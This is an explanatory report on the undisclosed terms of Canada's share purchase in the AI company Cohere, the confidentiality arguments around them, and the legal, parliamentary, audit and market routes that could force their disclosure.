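Any right or duty to invest in later rounds would show how free the government is to stop funding Cohere. The government's rights in a sale would show whether it could profit from a takeover that it also has to review. A board seat or special access to information could help the government negotiate a contract with Cohere by revealing the company's costs and plans, but rivals would want to know whether anyone with that access could also see their bids.

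Knowing the price per share would help a little in assessing the investors' interests, because a high price makes their existing shares look more valuable. Knowing whether the government bought any shares from existing investors would help more, because those investors would have received public money directly. The government describes the deal as an investment in Cohere, which suggests that it is buying new shares from the company, and there is no evidence that it bought any from Inovia or Radical.

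Knowing the government's exact stake would add little, since it has an interest in Cohere's success whether it owns 4 or 5 percent. Knowing the liquidation preference would be almost no help in judging whether a department chose software fairly.

Even the full contract would probably not show what Pichette owns through Inovia, whether Radical has kept its shares, or who at Digital Transformation Canada makes decisions about Cohere. MPs would need the officials' and advisers' declarations, and the agency's records of who took part in each decision, to find that out.

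## Evan Solomon's refusal to publish the terms, late November

On 23 November, four days after MPs questioned Pichette, BetaKit released a podcast interview with Solomon about the budget and the Cohere purchase. Soltys, the interviewer, asked why the government had chosen this approach and how much Canadians could expect to know about their growing technology portfolio. He also raised Hargreaves's objection about Ottawa's several roles. BetaKit published an edited version of the interview on 27 November.

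The headline on the edited version was that Canadians "won't know the terms". In the slightly softer introduction, Riehl wrote that Solomon would explain why taxpayers "shouldn't expect to learn more details" about the investment. Solomon may not have been free to promise more, because CDEV negotiated the contract and reports through Champagne. The introduction doesn't include his reasons, so it would be unfair to credit him with any particular argument for commercial confidentiality.

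### Why Solomon wanted shares

Solomon's reasons for buying into AI companies are clearer. He told Soltys that Canada is "not gonna wait for others to build the AI", and that those others might be people Canadians don't know or trust. They also discussed two chip companies that Canada had lost or was losing. AMD, an American chip maker that already owned shares in Cohere, was acquiring Taalas. Tenstorrent was founded in Canada but was based in the United States. Solomon said it was his job to give such companies reasons to stay.

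In the edited interview, he compared the problem to growing a plant. Canada plants the seed and fertilises it, then "someone else harvests it and we lose the IP and the company headquarters". Cohere's published commitments cover the headquarters but not the intellectual property (IP), such as patents and the rights to software.

Owning shares would not by itself stop a foreign company from buying a Canadian one. If Canada had owned 4.5 percent of Taalas, it would have received roughly 4.5 percent of what AMD paid, and AMD would still have got the company. To prevent a sale, the government needs a contractual right or has to use its powers over foreign takeovers. Solomon's main argument for the policy therefore depends on undisclosed terms.

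Solomon also promoted the budget's "Productivity Mega Deduction", which he said lowers the marginal effective tax rate for businesses to 6.4 percent. This rate measures how much tax reduces the return on an additional investment. There is a stronger case for explaining the details of a share purchase negotiated with one company than for explaining a tax deduction, because tax rules are public and every company that qualifies can use them.

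The podcast's written introduction leaves open the question about Ottawa's several roles. An earlier remark suggests Solomon sees some of the overlap as useful. In 2025 he told reporters he wanted to speed up federal purchasing for "qualified companies that we think are strategically important", according to BetaKit. By then, executives at another Canadian technology company, Dominion Dynamics, had described Cohere as "anointed" by the government. Using purchasing to help promising firms is defensible, but it doesn't resolve Hargreaves's concern about exactly this combination of roles.

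### The general case for confidentiality

Some of the usual arguments for keeping a government's commercial contracts confidential fit the Cohere case better than others, though Solomon or CDEV might choose different arguments.

The most familiar argument for keeping the terms secret is that competitors would use them. Suppose the contract releases a payment only if Cohere reaches US$1 billion in annual sales by the end of 2027. A rival bidding for a bank's business would learn how fast Cohere needs to grow. So would the bank, which might wait until December to ask for a discount. If Cohere missed the target, other customers might worry about whether it would survive to support their software. Taxpayers now share this risk. If disclosure reduced Cohere's value by 1 percent, a fully paid federal stake of $1.6 billion would lose about $16 million.

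This is a good reason to withhold sales targets, but not the whole contract. Knowing the order in which shareholders get repaid would help a competitor very little. The government has also published a figure that could cost Cohere money. Cohere must commit at least $1.7 billion to Canadian computing by 2030, and data-centre operators in Canada can use that knowledge when negotiating with it.

Another common argument is that investors should be treated equally. Investors in a financing round often sign the same main agreements, so publishing Canada's copy could reveal terms that Nvidia, Bell and Schwarz Group may have accepted on the understanding that they would stay private. If government investment always led to disclosure, some private investors might avoid these deals, and Ottawa wants them to invest alongside it.

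Canada probably doesn't share its most disputed rights with Cohere's other investors. Nvidia, for example, has no obvious reason to bargain for 1,000 Canadian jobs. When one investor wants something unusual, the company often grants it in a side letter, a separate agreement with that investor. If Cohere's promises to Canada are in a side letter, CDEV could publish most of it without exposing anyone else's terms. This is a better argument than the critics' usual reply that taxpayers, unlike Nvidia's shareholders, can't sell if they dislike an investment, which is true but doesn't address the other investors' interests. Private investors also don't keep everything secret. Schwarz Group's US$600 million commitment was public in April, as SiliconANGLE reported, six months before the round's first close.

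The government's bargaining position in later deals is a more serious concern, because Solomon and Champagne both expect Ottawa to buy more stakes. If Cohere's obligation to report on jobs ended in 2030, for example, the next company's lawyers would ask for the same end date and ignore whatever Cohere had conceded to get it. Publishing the whole contract would not prevent this, because negotiators would still quote the parts they liked.

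However, some of the people who will negotiate those deals probably already know many of the Cohere terms. Inovia took part in the Cohere round and invests in other Canadian technology companies. Cohere also has dozens of existing shareholders, and existing shareholders often learn what rights a new investor is getting because those rights can rank ahead of their own. Confidentiality agreements stop these investors from publishing the terms, but they will still remember them, so the next company's backers may know more about the government's last deal than taxpayers do.

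The Cohere contract would also be a poor template for many later investments. Riehl reported that Solomon said after the announcement that the Canadian Tech Growth Fund would take stakes in small and medium-sized companies. A company worth $50 million can't expect the same terms as one worth $35.7 billion. If Ottawa obtained strong protections from Cohere, publishing them might even help it in later negotiations, since a smaller company would find it hard to refuse what Cohere had accepted.

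The last of the usual arguments for confidentiality is that it keeps politics out of investment decisions. If everyone knew that a $400 million payment depended on a target due in March, opposition MPs and local politicians would campaign over it, and CDEV would struggle to decide as an ordinary investor would. Governments set up Crown corporations partly to avoid this kind of pressure.

The Cohere deal is already political, since Carney announced it and two ministers have defended it in public. Confidentiality can make political pressure more effective. If Cohere missed a target shortly before an election, a minister might want the next payment to go ahead anyway. CDEV's directors could point to the target when they refused if it were public, but they could waive a confidential one without anyone outside noticing.

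### Who could be harmed, term by term

The Conservatives asked about several different terms, and publishing them would not cause the same harm.

**Percentage owned.** The ingredients for an estimate have been public since McIntyre (2026), in *AI company Cohere valued at $35.7B as Canada’s government takes a stake*, reported the size of the round and the government's maximum. The exact figure could still reveal something that Cohere has declined to disclose, which is how much of its $7 billion target it has raised. Suppose the government announced that its full $1.6 billion had bought 4.8 percent of Cohere, at the same price as everyone else. The company's post-money valuation would be:

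$1.6 billion ÷ 0.048 = $33.3 billion.

Subtracting the pre-money valuation of $28.7 billion from the post-money valuation leaves $4.6 billion of new money. An investor who was still negotiating would learn that Cohere was well short of its target and could press for better terms.

This is a legitimate reason for caution, but only until the round closes. Meanwhile, the government could say that its stake will be under 5 percent. On the same assumptions, that would reveal only that the round had raised more than $3.3 billion, and Cohere's chief financial officer has already said that the first close included most of the money.

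If Canada paid the same price as the other investors, publishing it would reveal little, because the valuation is already public. If Canada paid more, disclosure would mostly embarrass ministers. If Canada paid less, disclosure could hurt Cohere, because investors still considering the round might demand the same discount. The share class is more sensitive than the price, because later investors would want repayment rights at least as good as Canada's. But careful investors would insist on seeing the existing rights before buying, so publication would give them the information only a little earlier.

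A board seat for a government representative could worry Cohere's foreign customers. Intel warned its investors that government ownership might have that effect on its own customers abroad. A German ministry that buys "sovereign" AI may not want someone chosen by the Canadian government to see its supplier's confidential papers. Keeping the terms secret would do little to reassure the ministry, because it can ask Cohere directly and will draw its own conclusions if Cohere won't answer. If Canada has no seat and no special access to information, Cohere would benefit from saying so.

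A yearly hiring target would be useful to recruiters and to engineers negotiating their salaries, but they can already work out most of it, since 1,000 jobs in just over four years is about 240 a year. The starting headcount and the definition of a technical job are even less sensitive, but CDEV has a strong case for withholding milestones based on sales or product launches.

It is hard to see how a competitor could exploit a penalty for missing a jobs target. A very large penalty, such as having to buy back all of Canada's shares at once, might alarm Cohere's customers, but not knowing the penalty might alarm them just as much. Disclosure could hurt the government more if the penalties are weak, because other companies would learn how little they would pay for breaking a promise to it. This makes the bargaining argument awkward for ministers to use here, since it is strongest when they have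 protected taxpayers badly.

The promise to stay Canadian attracted attention from the start, and Potter (2026) put it in the headline of *Ottawa’s $1.6 billion stake in Cohere comes with a promise*. A veto over a sale or relocation could hurt Cohere's other shareholders, because a foreign company that expected Ottawa to refuse might not bid. But most of that harm would occur even if the public didn't know about the veto, because any serious bidder would ask to read the contract. Publicity would also serve Solomon's purpose by discouraging bidders before they started.

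If the government has no veto over a sale, it might prefer to keep potential buyers unsure whether it has one. That would discourage only the least determined buyers, because a bidder's lawyers would soon discover that there was no veto. The public would probably find out only after someone had made an offer.

On this test, CDEV has good reasons to withhold commercial milestones and temporary reasons to withhold the exact percentage and any discount. It has a weak case for withholding the board rights, penalties and vetoes, which are most of what Lewis asked about. An unusual clause could change this assessment, but only people who have read the contract would know whether there is one.

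### Between secrecy and full publication

The government has more choices than publishing the whole contract or relying on its October announcement.

The government's simplest option is to publish a summary, as it did for its previous support for Cohere. The federal register of grants and contributions has an entry for the $240 million computing agreement, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Advancing state-of-the-art Enterprise Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models*. It gives the agreement's number, value, purpose, expected results and dates (10 March 2025 to 30 April 2049). Similar dates for the headquarters commitment would show whether it expires.

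That register covers grants and contributions, so a share purchase doesn't naturally belong in it. The federal commitment to Cohere has grown almost sevenfold while shifting to a form of support with less routine disclosure. This gap may be an accident of how the government designed the register, but it will matter more as Ottawa buys more shares. The government could create a similar register for its shareholdings.

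BDC's page on its own Cohere shares is less useful because it leaves out the price and percentage. A one-page summary of the 2026 purchase could answer most of the important questions, many with a yes or no. It would list the share class, any board seat or veto, the remedy for each broken commitment and the date each remedy ends.

Delayed release suits information that becomes less sensitive with time. CDEV could promise to publish the exact stake and the price within, say, three months of the round's final close. The promise needs a date or a definite event, because a government that postpones publication "until it is no longer sensitive" can postpone it forever. Delay works badly for penalties, since publishing them in 2031 would be mainly of historical interest and people need to know about them while Cohere is still working towards its targets.

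Publishing a redacted contract would let the public read its actual wording, except for the sensitive parts. This is better than a summary for commitments such as the $1.7 billion for computing, where the exact meaning of "commit" matters a great deal. It is hard to decide who should choose the redactions, because Cohere and CDEV both have reasons to remove too much and outsiders can't judge a redaction without seeing the text underneath. An independent reviewer could help, as could a short reason beside each redaction.

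MPs could also read the full contract in private, as they did with most of the Volkswagen agreement in 2023. Of these options, only this one would let anyone outside government check the commercial milestones. Few MPs have negotiated a venture investment, so they would need an adviser in the room. They would also need permission to report some conclusions, or the public would again have only rival descriptions of the contract. The committee could agree in advance on questions whose answers it may publish, such as whether Cohere must pay anything if it moves its headquarters.

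Different terms call for different treatment:

| Term | Form of disclosure | When |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage owned | "Under 5 percent", then the exact figure | Now, then after the final close |
| Price and share class | Published summary | After the final close |
| Board seat or observer | Published summary | Now |
| Job milestones | Contract wording | Now |
| Sales and product milestones | Redacted, with private review by MPs | MPs now, the public once the targets have passed |
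| Penalties | Contract wording | Now |
| Vetoes over a sale or relocation | Contract wording | Now |

CDEV may have signed a confidentiality agreement that rules some of this out. If so, it would need consent from Cohere, and perhaps from other investors. Ministers could ask for that consent and publicly name anyone who refused. For later deals, they could tell companies at the start which terms they intend to publish, so that nobody invests under a false impression.

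### Whether progress reports are enough

If the public can read them, the progress reports that the Prime Minister's office promised could be better evidence of what Canada gained than the contract, which contains only promises.

But readers would struggle to judge the government's conduct from them. Suppose a report shows that Cohere has created 400 of its 1,000 jobs by the end of 2028, somewhat behind an even pace. The contract may have no target for 2028, so CDEV has nothing to enforce yet. CDEV may have chosen to waive a target. Or the government may never have had a remedy. Readers would see the same number of jobs in each case and could not tell whether to blame Cohere, CDEV or the ministers who approved the deal.

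Even Cohere's progress on some of the commitments would be hard to assess. One small partnership might satisfy the research promise. Cohere would fully meet the headquarters promise every year until it left, and by then a report would be too late to be useful.

A Western Standard opinion piece about the earlier computing money shows how little information outsiders had. It cited Stellantis's Brampton plant, where $105 million and roughly 3,000 expected jobs "vanished" when Jeep production left, and said one could "only hope" the episode had led the government to impose stronger, mandatory requirements on Cohere. A progress report on Brampton could have accurately recorded the missing jobs without telling workers whether Stellantis had any obligations.

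The reports will therefore be enough only if the government also publishes the enforcement clauses. For each of the five commitments, it could state what remedy applies if Cohere doesn't meet it and how long that remedy lasts. CDEV could do this without disclosing any sales figures.

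## Ways the terms could still come out, as of December 2026

If ministers won't publish the enforcement clauses, others can try to force their release. Anyone in Canada can ask CDEV for the contract under the access-to-information law, and MPs can demand it in Parliament. Two federal watchdogs can examine the deal, and Cohere would have to disclose a lot about itself if it listed on a stock exchange. CDEV must also publish annual accounts.

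### What the access law protects

The Government of Canada's *Access to Information Act* (1985) gives people a right to see records that federal institutions hold, with exceptions. It has applied to CDEV since 1 September 2005, according to CDEV's *Access to Information Act Annual Report to Parliament* (2025). Departments must publish details of contracts over $10,000 without waiting for a request, but CDEV does not have to.

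Two of the exceptions matter most for Cohere. Section 18, which protects the government's own economic interests, lets CDEV withhold information that could reasonably be expected to hurt its competitive position or interfere with its negotiations. CDEV would probably cite the deals that Ottawa hopes to make with other companies.

Section 18 also covers information about "a contemplated sale or purchase of securities", if disclosing it would injure the government's finances or give someone an undue benefit. This is normally an argument for secrecy before a purchase. Because Canada is paying Cohere in stages, CDEV could argue that it is still contemplating the later instalments. That argument would be weak if CDEV has already signed a contract to pay them.

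Another part of the section covers valuable business information that "belongs to" the government. In *Port Alberni Port Authority (Re)* (2025), a dispute over forklift rental rates, the Information Commissioner doubted that the rates belonged to the port, because the port may have negotiated them with the supplier. The same doubt would apply to terms that CDEV negotiated with Cohere. Parliament has given a few institutions, including Canada Post and Export Development Canada, broader protection for their confidential business information, but CDEV is not one of them.

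Section 20 of the Access to Information Act protects other parties, in this case Cohere and its private investors. It covers trade secrets, confidential business information that a company supplied to the government, and information whose release would be likely to cause the company material loss, weaken its competitive position or interfere with its negotiations. CDEV "shall refuse" to release this information, whereas under section 18 it "may refuse". The main exception is consent. CDEV could release Cohere's protected information if Cohere agreed, but would need separate consent for anything that belonged to Nvidia or Schwarz Group.

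Canadian courts have generally held that a company does not "supply" a contract term to the government if the two sides negotiated it. Cohere's sales forecasts could therefore qualify as confidential information that it supplied, but a penalty for missing the jobs target probably could not. To keep the penalty secret, Cohere would have to show that disclosure was likely to harm the company.

The law also has a public-interest override, but it is of little use here. It never applies to trade secrets. Other information can be released only if disclosure would serve public health, public safety or environmental protection, and that interest must clearly outweigh the harm to the company. Getting value for taxpayers' money doesn't count as such an interest. A requester might argue that Cohere's promise to work with the Canadian AI Safety Institute concerns public safety, but at best that would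 release one clause.

### How Bombardier lost

The Federal Court's *Bombardier Inc. v. Attorney General of Canada* (2019) shows how these rules can apply when a company has received federal money. The government had helped pay for two of Bombardier's aircraft programmes, and the company repaid the money as the programmes earned revenue. Requesters wanted to know how much it had received and repaid. By the hearing, the two sides were arguing over eight entries in government spreadsheets.

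Bombardier argued that rivals such as Embraer could combine the figures with public information and work out enough about its finances to undercut its prices. Justice Mactavish was not persuaded. A company has to show a risk of harm "well beyond" or "considerably above" a mere possibility, though it doesn't have to prove that the harm will probably happen. Vague predictions from its own staff are not enough.

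The confidentiality clauses in Bombardier's funding agreements didn't prevent disclosure either. A typical clause was subject to the access law, so the company knew that the government might have to release information. A confidentiality agreement between CDEV and Cohere would not be enough by itself to block a request, because a federal institution can't sign away its duties under the act. Bombardier's agreements also listed facts the government could publish, such as a description of the project and the amount authorised. If Cohere's contract has a similar list, the October announcement may simply contain what was on it.

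However, the case was easier for the requesters than one about Cohere would be. A Bombardier vice-president had signed forms in 2008 allowing the government to release most of the repayment figures in response to parliamentary requests, which made it hard to claim later that they were confidential. The entries were also historical totals, while an investor's current rights may be more sensitive.

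CDEV could find more support in an earlier case about the vaccine maker Aventis, which Bombardier cited. The court allowed the release of the total the government had paid but protected the number of doses, because competitors could have calculated the price per dose from the two figures. Canada's exact percentage stake in Cohere raises a similar problem while the Series E round is open, since outsiders could use it to calculate how much the company has raised. But this argument would not help CDEV withhold a veto or a penalty, because neither would let outsiders calculate such a figure.

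### One request, from filing to court

Suppose a Toronto resident asks on 7 December 2026 for the government's shareholder agreement with Cohere and any side letters. The fee is $5. CDEV's *Transparency you can trust* explains that the requester has to name the CDEV company they are asking. A requester could name the wrong one, because CDEV often uses subsidiaries for particular deals. In 2024 it incorporated 16342451 Canada Inc. to make a federal loan to the satellite company Telesat. If it did something similar for Cohere, the resident might need to pay another $5 and ask the subsidiary too.

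CDEV would have 30 days to answer, until 6 January 2027, but could extend that deadline to consult others. Before releasing anything that section 20 might protect, it would have to notify the companies concerned and let them object. This process could be slow if Nvidia, Bell and the others all signed the same agreement.

The requester would most likely receive a copy with parts blacked out, since the act requires institutions to release whatever they can reasonably separate from the protected material. CDEV closed 11 requests in the year to March 2025. It released some of the records in six cases and all of them in one, and found none in the other four. Five of the 11 requests took two months or less, and one took more than a year. CDEV counted all of them as on time because the act allows extensions.

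If the blacked-out parts include terms such as a sales milestone, a veto over a foreign takeover or a penalty for missing the jobs target, the requester could complain within 60 days to the Information Commissioner, an independent officer of Parliament. The commissioner can read the full agreement and has been able to order institutions to release records since 2019. The commissioner has no fixed deadline for finishing an investigation.

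CDEV or Cohere would then have to justify each redaction. In the Office of the Information Commissioner's *Transport Canada (Re)* (2025), the department lost some of its exemptions because it offered no argument for them. The airline Harbour Air did not respond to the commissioner's notice that she intended to order disclosure. Cohere would presumably oppose disclosure more actively.

The sales milestone would probably stay secret, because it is commercial information that rivals could use and that may come from Cohere's own forecasts. The jobs penalty would be hard to withhold under section 20, so CDEV would have to argue that disclosure would harm its future negotiations. The case for withholding the veto would be stronger than for the jobs penalty but weaker than for the sales milestone, because Cohere could argue that publicity would put off potential buyers. A mixed result like this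 would not be unusual. In a recent dispute, the Federal Court (2026) applied the same four-part test for confidential information that it had used for Bombardier and found the information only partly exempt.

If the commissioner ordered CDEV to release the penalty and the veto, CDEV or Cohere could take the matter to the Federal Court, which would consider the question afresh, and CDEV could normally withhold the clauses until the court ruled. A requester who lost before the commissioner could also go to court. Bombardier's case ended almost ten years after the first request, but the commissioner could only make recommendations then. A case about Cohere should be quicker, though it could easily last two or three years. The jobs and computing commitments run only to 2030, so a company could keep their penalties secret for much of the remaining term by drawing out the case, even if it eventually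 lost.

Someone may already have filed such a request. The government's public database lists only completed requests, so one that CDEV received in November might not appear there for months.

### What CDEV has to report

The Financial Administration Act, which sets the rules for Crown corporations, requires CDEV to publish quarterly financial reports, an annual report with audited accounts, and a summary of its corporate plan. The finance minister tables the annual report and the plan summary in Parliament. The act doesn't require ministers to table information that would damage CDEV's commercial interests. This exception covers harm to CDEV, not to Cohere, but CDEV could argue that anything harmful to Cohere also reduces the value of the government's shares.

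The first place to look is CDEV's report for the quarter that ended on 30 September, which it had to publish by 29 November. Canada announced the Cohere investment after the quarter ended, so the main figures would not include it. But CDEV's *First Quarter Report* (2026) confirms that CDEV prepares its quarterly accounts under the international standard IAS 34, which requires a company to describe significant events after the period. A commitment of up to $1.6 billion would probably count as one, although a note could meet the standard while adding very little to the October announcement.

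CDEV's accounts for 2026, which will cover the year to 31 December, should be more useful. CDEV has to send its annual report to the minister within three months of that date. The *2025 Annual Report* (2026) came out in May, so the next one will probably appear in spring 2027.

If CDEV or one of its subsidiaries holds the shares, those accounts will have to include whatever it has paid for them by the end of the year, and should disclose any large amount it is contractually bound to pay later. They will also have to include an estimate of the shares' value. An estimate well below the price would suggest that Canada had paid extra for the company's promises, unless Cohere's prospects had worsened since October.

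However, CDEV might not report Cohere separately. It could combine the shares with other investments, and the full $1.6 billion would be only about 2 percent of the $75 billion in assets it manages. Its last annual report included a total of $4.9 billion that a subsidiary, the Canada Growth Fund, had committed to 18 investments, and readers can learn almost nothing about any one company from a total like that.

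Accounting rules would not normally require CDEV to publish the percentage it owns if the stake is around 4 or 5 percent. But if Canada has a board seat or some other way to take part in Cohere's decisions, CDEV's accountants might conclude that it has "significant influence" over the company. CDEV would then have to account for the shares differently and, if the investment was material, disclose the percentage. The accounting method would therefore be a clue to how much influence Canada bought. In either case, the rules would not require CDEV to publish the wording of a veto or the penalty for missing the jobs target.

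The corporate plan summary is a better place to look for the payment schedule, because it covers spending CDEV expects in future years. If the next one forecast $500 million for Cohere in 2027 and $300 million in 2028, outsiders would have a good idea of the size and timing of the instalments. But the next summary may arrive late, as CDEV's *2025–2029 Corporate Plan Summary* (2025) is dated October 2025, ten months into the first year it covers.

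Cabinet may also have issued a directive telling CDEV to buy the shares, as it did for the Telesat loan. Ministers generally have to table such directives in Parliament, though they can wait if early publication would hurt the corporation. A directive would probably identify the buyer and the maximum amount, and might set conditions, but it would not normally include the contract.

If a department holds the shares instead of CDEV, most of this doesn't apply. The shares would appear in the Public Accounts, the government's annual financial statements, which cover the year to 31 March and usually come out in the fall.

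### Written questions and committees

Any MP can, without a vote, put a written question about the terms to the government and ask for an answer within 45 days. The government has to respond, but it can reply that the terms are commercially confidential, and the Speaker won't judge whether the answer is good enough.

Narrow questions are harder for a minister to refuse than a general request for "the terms". If an MP asks whether Canada can veto a sale of Cohere, whether the headquarters commitment has an end date and whether Cohere would owe any money for missing the jobs target, the minister has to refuse each question separately. It is difficult to explain how disclosing whether the headquarters commitment has an end date would help a competitor.

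House committees have much stronger powers. They can call witnesses and require documents, as Lethbridge News Now's *Liberals formalize majority, pass motion to restructure committees* (2026) notes. A committee could summon CDEV's chief executive or order the corporation to hand over the contract, and neither the access law nor a confidentiality agreement limits this power. But using it takes a majority, which the opposition hasn't had since April.

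After the 2025 election left the Liberals with a minority in the House, the parties agreed to committees of four Liberals, four Conservatives and one Bloc Québécois member, CJME reported. The Liberals gained a majority through by-elections and defections, and on 27 April 2026 they passed a motion to take control of the committees. The motion's text, published by openparliament.ca, gives most committees seven Liberals, four Conservatives and one Bloc member.

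Four committees, including government operations and public accounts, have five Liberals, four Conservatives and one Bloc member. An opposition MP chairs each committee and votes only to break a tie, so the Liberals win five to four if everyone follows party lines. The government operations committee could question Pichette about Cohere in November, but its opposition members can't force CDEV to produce the contract without at least one Liberal's help.

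Liberal members might agree to something milder, such as letting MPs read the terms under supervision, as they did with the Volkswagen contract. The industry committee arranged that reading in 2023, when the Liberals lacked a majority, so it is weak evidence that they would agree to one now.

### The 2024 order and today's numbers

The House as a whole can also order the government to produce documents. It did so in June 2024, after the Auditor General found that Sustainable Development Technology Canada (SDTC), a federally funded foundation that supported clean-technology companies, had given money to ineligible projects and mismanaged conflicts of interest. The Liberals had a minority, so the opposition parties could outvote them. The opposition ordered the government, the foundation and the Auditor General to give their records to the House's law clerk, who was to pass them to the police.

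The government handed over some of the records with redactions and withheld others. In September 2024 the Speaker ruled that the government appeared to have breached the House's privileges. MPs must debate such a ruling ahead of most other business, and the Conservatives kept the debate going for the rest of the fall, so the government could pass hardly any legislation. On 6 January 2025, Justin Trudeau, then prime minister, ended the parliamentary session, which also ended the debate. MPs had still not received all the records they had ordered.

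The House's formal power is nearly unlimited, but it has no quick way to make a determined government comply. An order for the Cohere contract should cause less trouble than the SDTC order, which involved thousands of pages and raised the question of whether politicians should gather evidence for the police. The House would need only a handful of documents from one corporation, and it could tell the law clerk to remove sales targets before MPs saw them. Unless the jobs penalty was embarrassing, ministers would also have less reason to risk months of paralysis to keep it secret.

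At present, though, the opposition can't pass such an order. Aiello (2026) reported in *Victoires libérales dans trois élections partielles* that three by-election wins had brought the Liberals to 173 of the 343 seats and restored the majority they had lost to resignations over the summer. By early December the Conservatives had 136 seats, the Bloc 21, the New Democrats five and the Greens one, and several seats were vacant. Even if the opposition parties won every vacant seat and voted together, they would have only 170 votes.

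The Conservatives could still force a vote on releasing the Cohere contract. Opposition parties choose the subject of debate on 22 days a year, and the Conservatives could use one of those days to propose an order requiring the government to produce it. They would lose, but Liberal MPs would have to vote publicly to keep it secret. As of early December, there were no reports that the House or a committee had voted on such an order.

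Party standings in the House could change again, as they did three times in 2026. If the Liberals lost a few more seats, the House could order the documents directly. Committee membership would not change automatically, because the April motion fixed it for the rest of this Parliament, but a House majority could vote to change it.

Senate committees can also send for documents, and most senators belong to groups that don't answer to a party leader in the Commons. The Liberal majority in the House can't stop senators from using this power, though senators seldom use it to confront a government.

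### What the two watchdogs can see

The Auditor General has wide access to federal records and normally audits Crown corporations, alone or jointly with a private firm. CDEV's auditors will need to see enough of the Cohere contract to check the value of the shares, so they will probably learn about the share class, the repayment rights and the conditions for later instalments well before the public does.

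Auditors who see the terms won't necessarily publish them. An annual audit gives an opinion on whether the accounts are fair, and a bad deal for taxpayers can still be recorded correctly. The Auditor General also examines how each large Crown corporation is managed, but the law requires this only once every ten years. A separate audit of how ministers and departments decided on the Cohere investment would be more useful. MPs can ask for one, but the Auditor General chooses the subjects of those audits, and neither the cabinet nor a committee can order one. An audit that began now would probably not finish before 2028.

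An Auditor General's report could describe the contract's weaknesses without publishing the contract. After the GM and Chrysler rescue, for example, the auditors reported that GM had further production and research targets but left out the figures. People can't get the contract by requesting the copy held by the Auditor General's office, because the access law protects records that the office obtains during an audit.

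The Parliamentary Budget Officer (PBO) has a narrower job than the Auditor General but could estimate the deal's cost, which the Auditor General probably wouldn't do. The PBO has a legal right to financial information from departments and Crown corporations, except for cabinet secrets and some other material. Commercial confidentiality is not one of the exceptions, so CDEV could not cite it to withhold the share price or repayment rights from the PBO.

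But the law also forbids the PBO from publishing the kinds of information that sections 18 and 20 of the access law protect, so the office would have to release a conclusion without some of the figures behind it. For example, it might report only what the shares were worth to an ordinary investor. Readers would have to trust the calculation, but this would still be the best public answer to Chambers's question about whether taxpayers got a good deal.

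This route also avoids the Liberal majority. The PBO can start a study without a request, and its report on Air Canada shows that it can value a government shareholding. It could probably finish in months. A letter to the PBO is more likely than an access request to help someone find out whether Canada overpaid, but it would help much less with finding out whether Canada can stop a foreign takeover.

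### If Cohere sells shares to the public

To list on a stock exchange and sell shares to the public, Cohere would have to publish a prospectus, a detailed description of the company for potential investors. Canadian law requires a prospectus to give "full, true and plain disclosure" of all material facts, which are facts that could significantly affect the share price. Investors can sue if it is misleading. These rules make a prospectus more reliable than a press release, and a vote in Parliament cannot delay it.

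A prospectus would disclose much about Cohere's finances, including audited figures for sales, which outsiders have had to estimate. It would also describe the classes of shares, and its accounts would normally explain the repayment rights of the preferred shares, including any that Canada held.

However, a prospectus might not name Canada as a shareholder. A Canadian prospectus has to identify shareholders with more than 10 percent of the votes, and the U.S. threshold is 5 percent. If the estimate of about 4.5 percent is right, Canada's stake would fall just below the U.S. threshold. Cohere might still mention the government as a selling point or a risk, as Intel did.

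Cohere would also have to file its most important contracts, with some redactions. The agreement containing its commitments to Canada would probably count as one of them, especially if it carried large penalties. A veto over takeovers would matter even more to people buying the shares, because acquirers often pay well above the market price.

Investors in private companies commonly lose their board seats and vetoes when the company goes public. The public might therefore learn what powers Canada had negotiated just as Canada gave them up. But if Canada had insisted on keeping a veto after a listing, Cohere would have to disclose it to investors.

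A stock market listing is the event most likely to reveal the terms of Canada's investment. Cohere's directors and main shareholders would decide when to list, if they ever do. The company has just arranged to raise up to $7 billion privately, so it needs money from the stock market less than it did a year ago, and Canada's investment may have delayed a listing.
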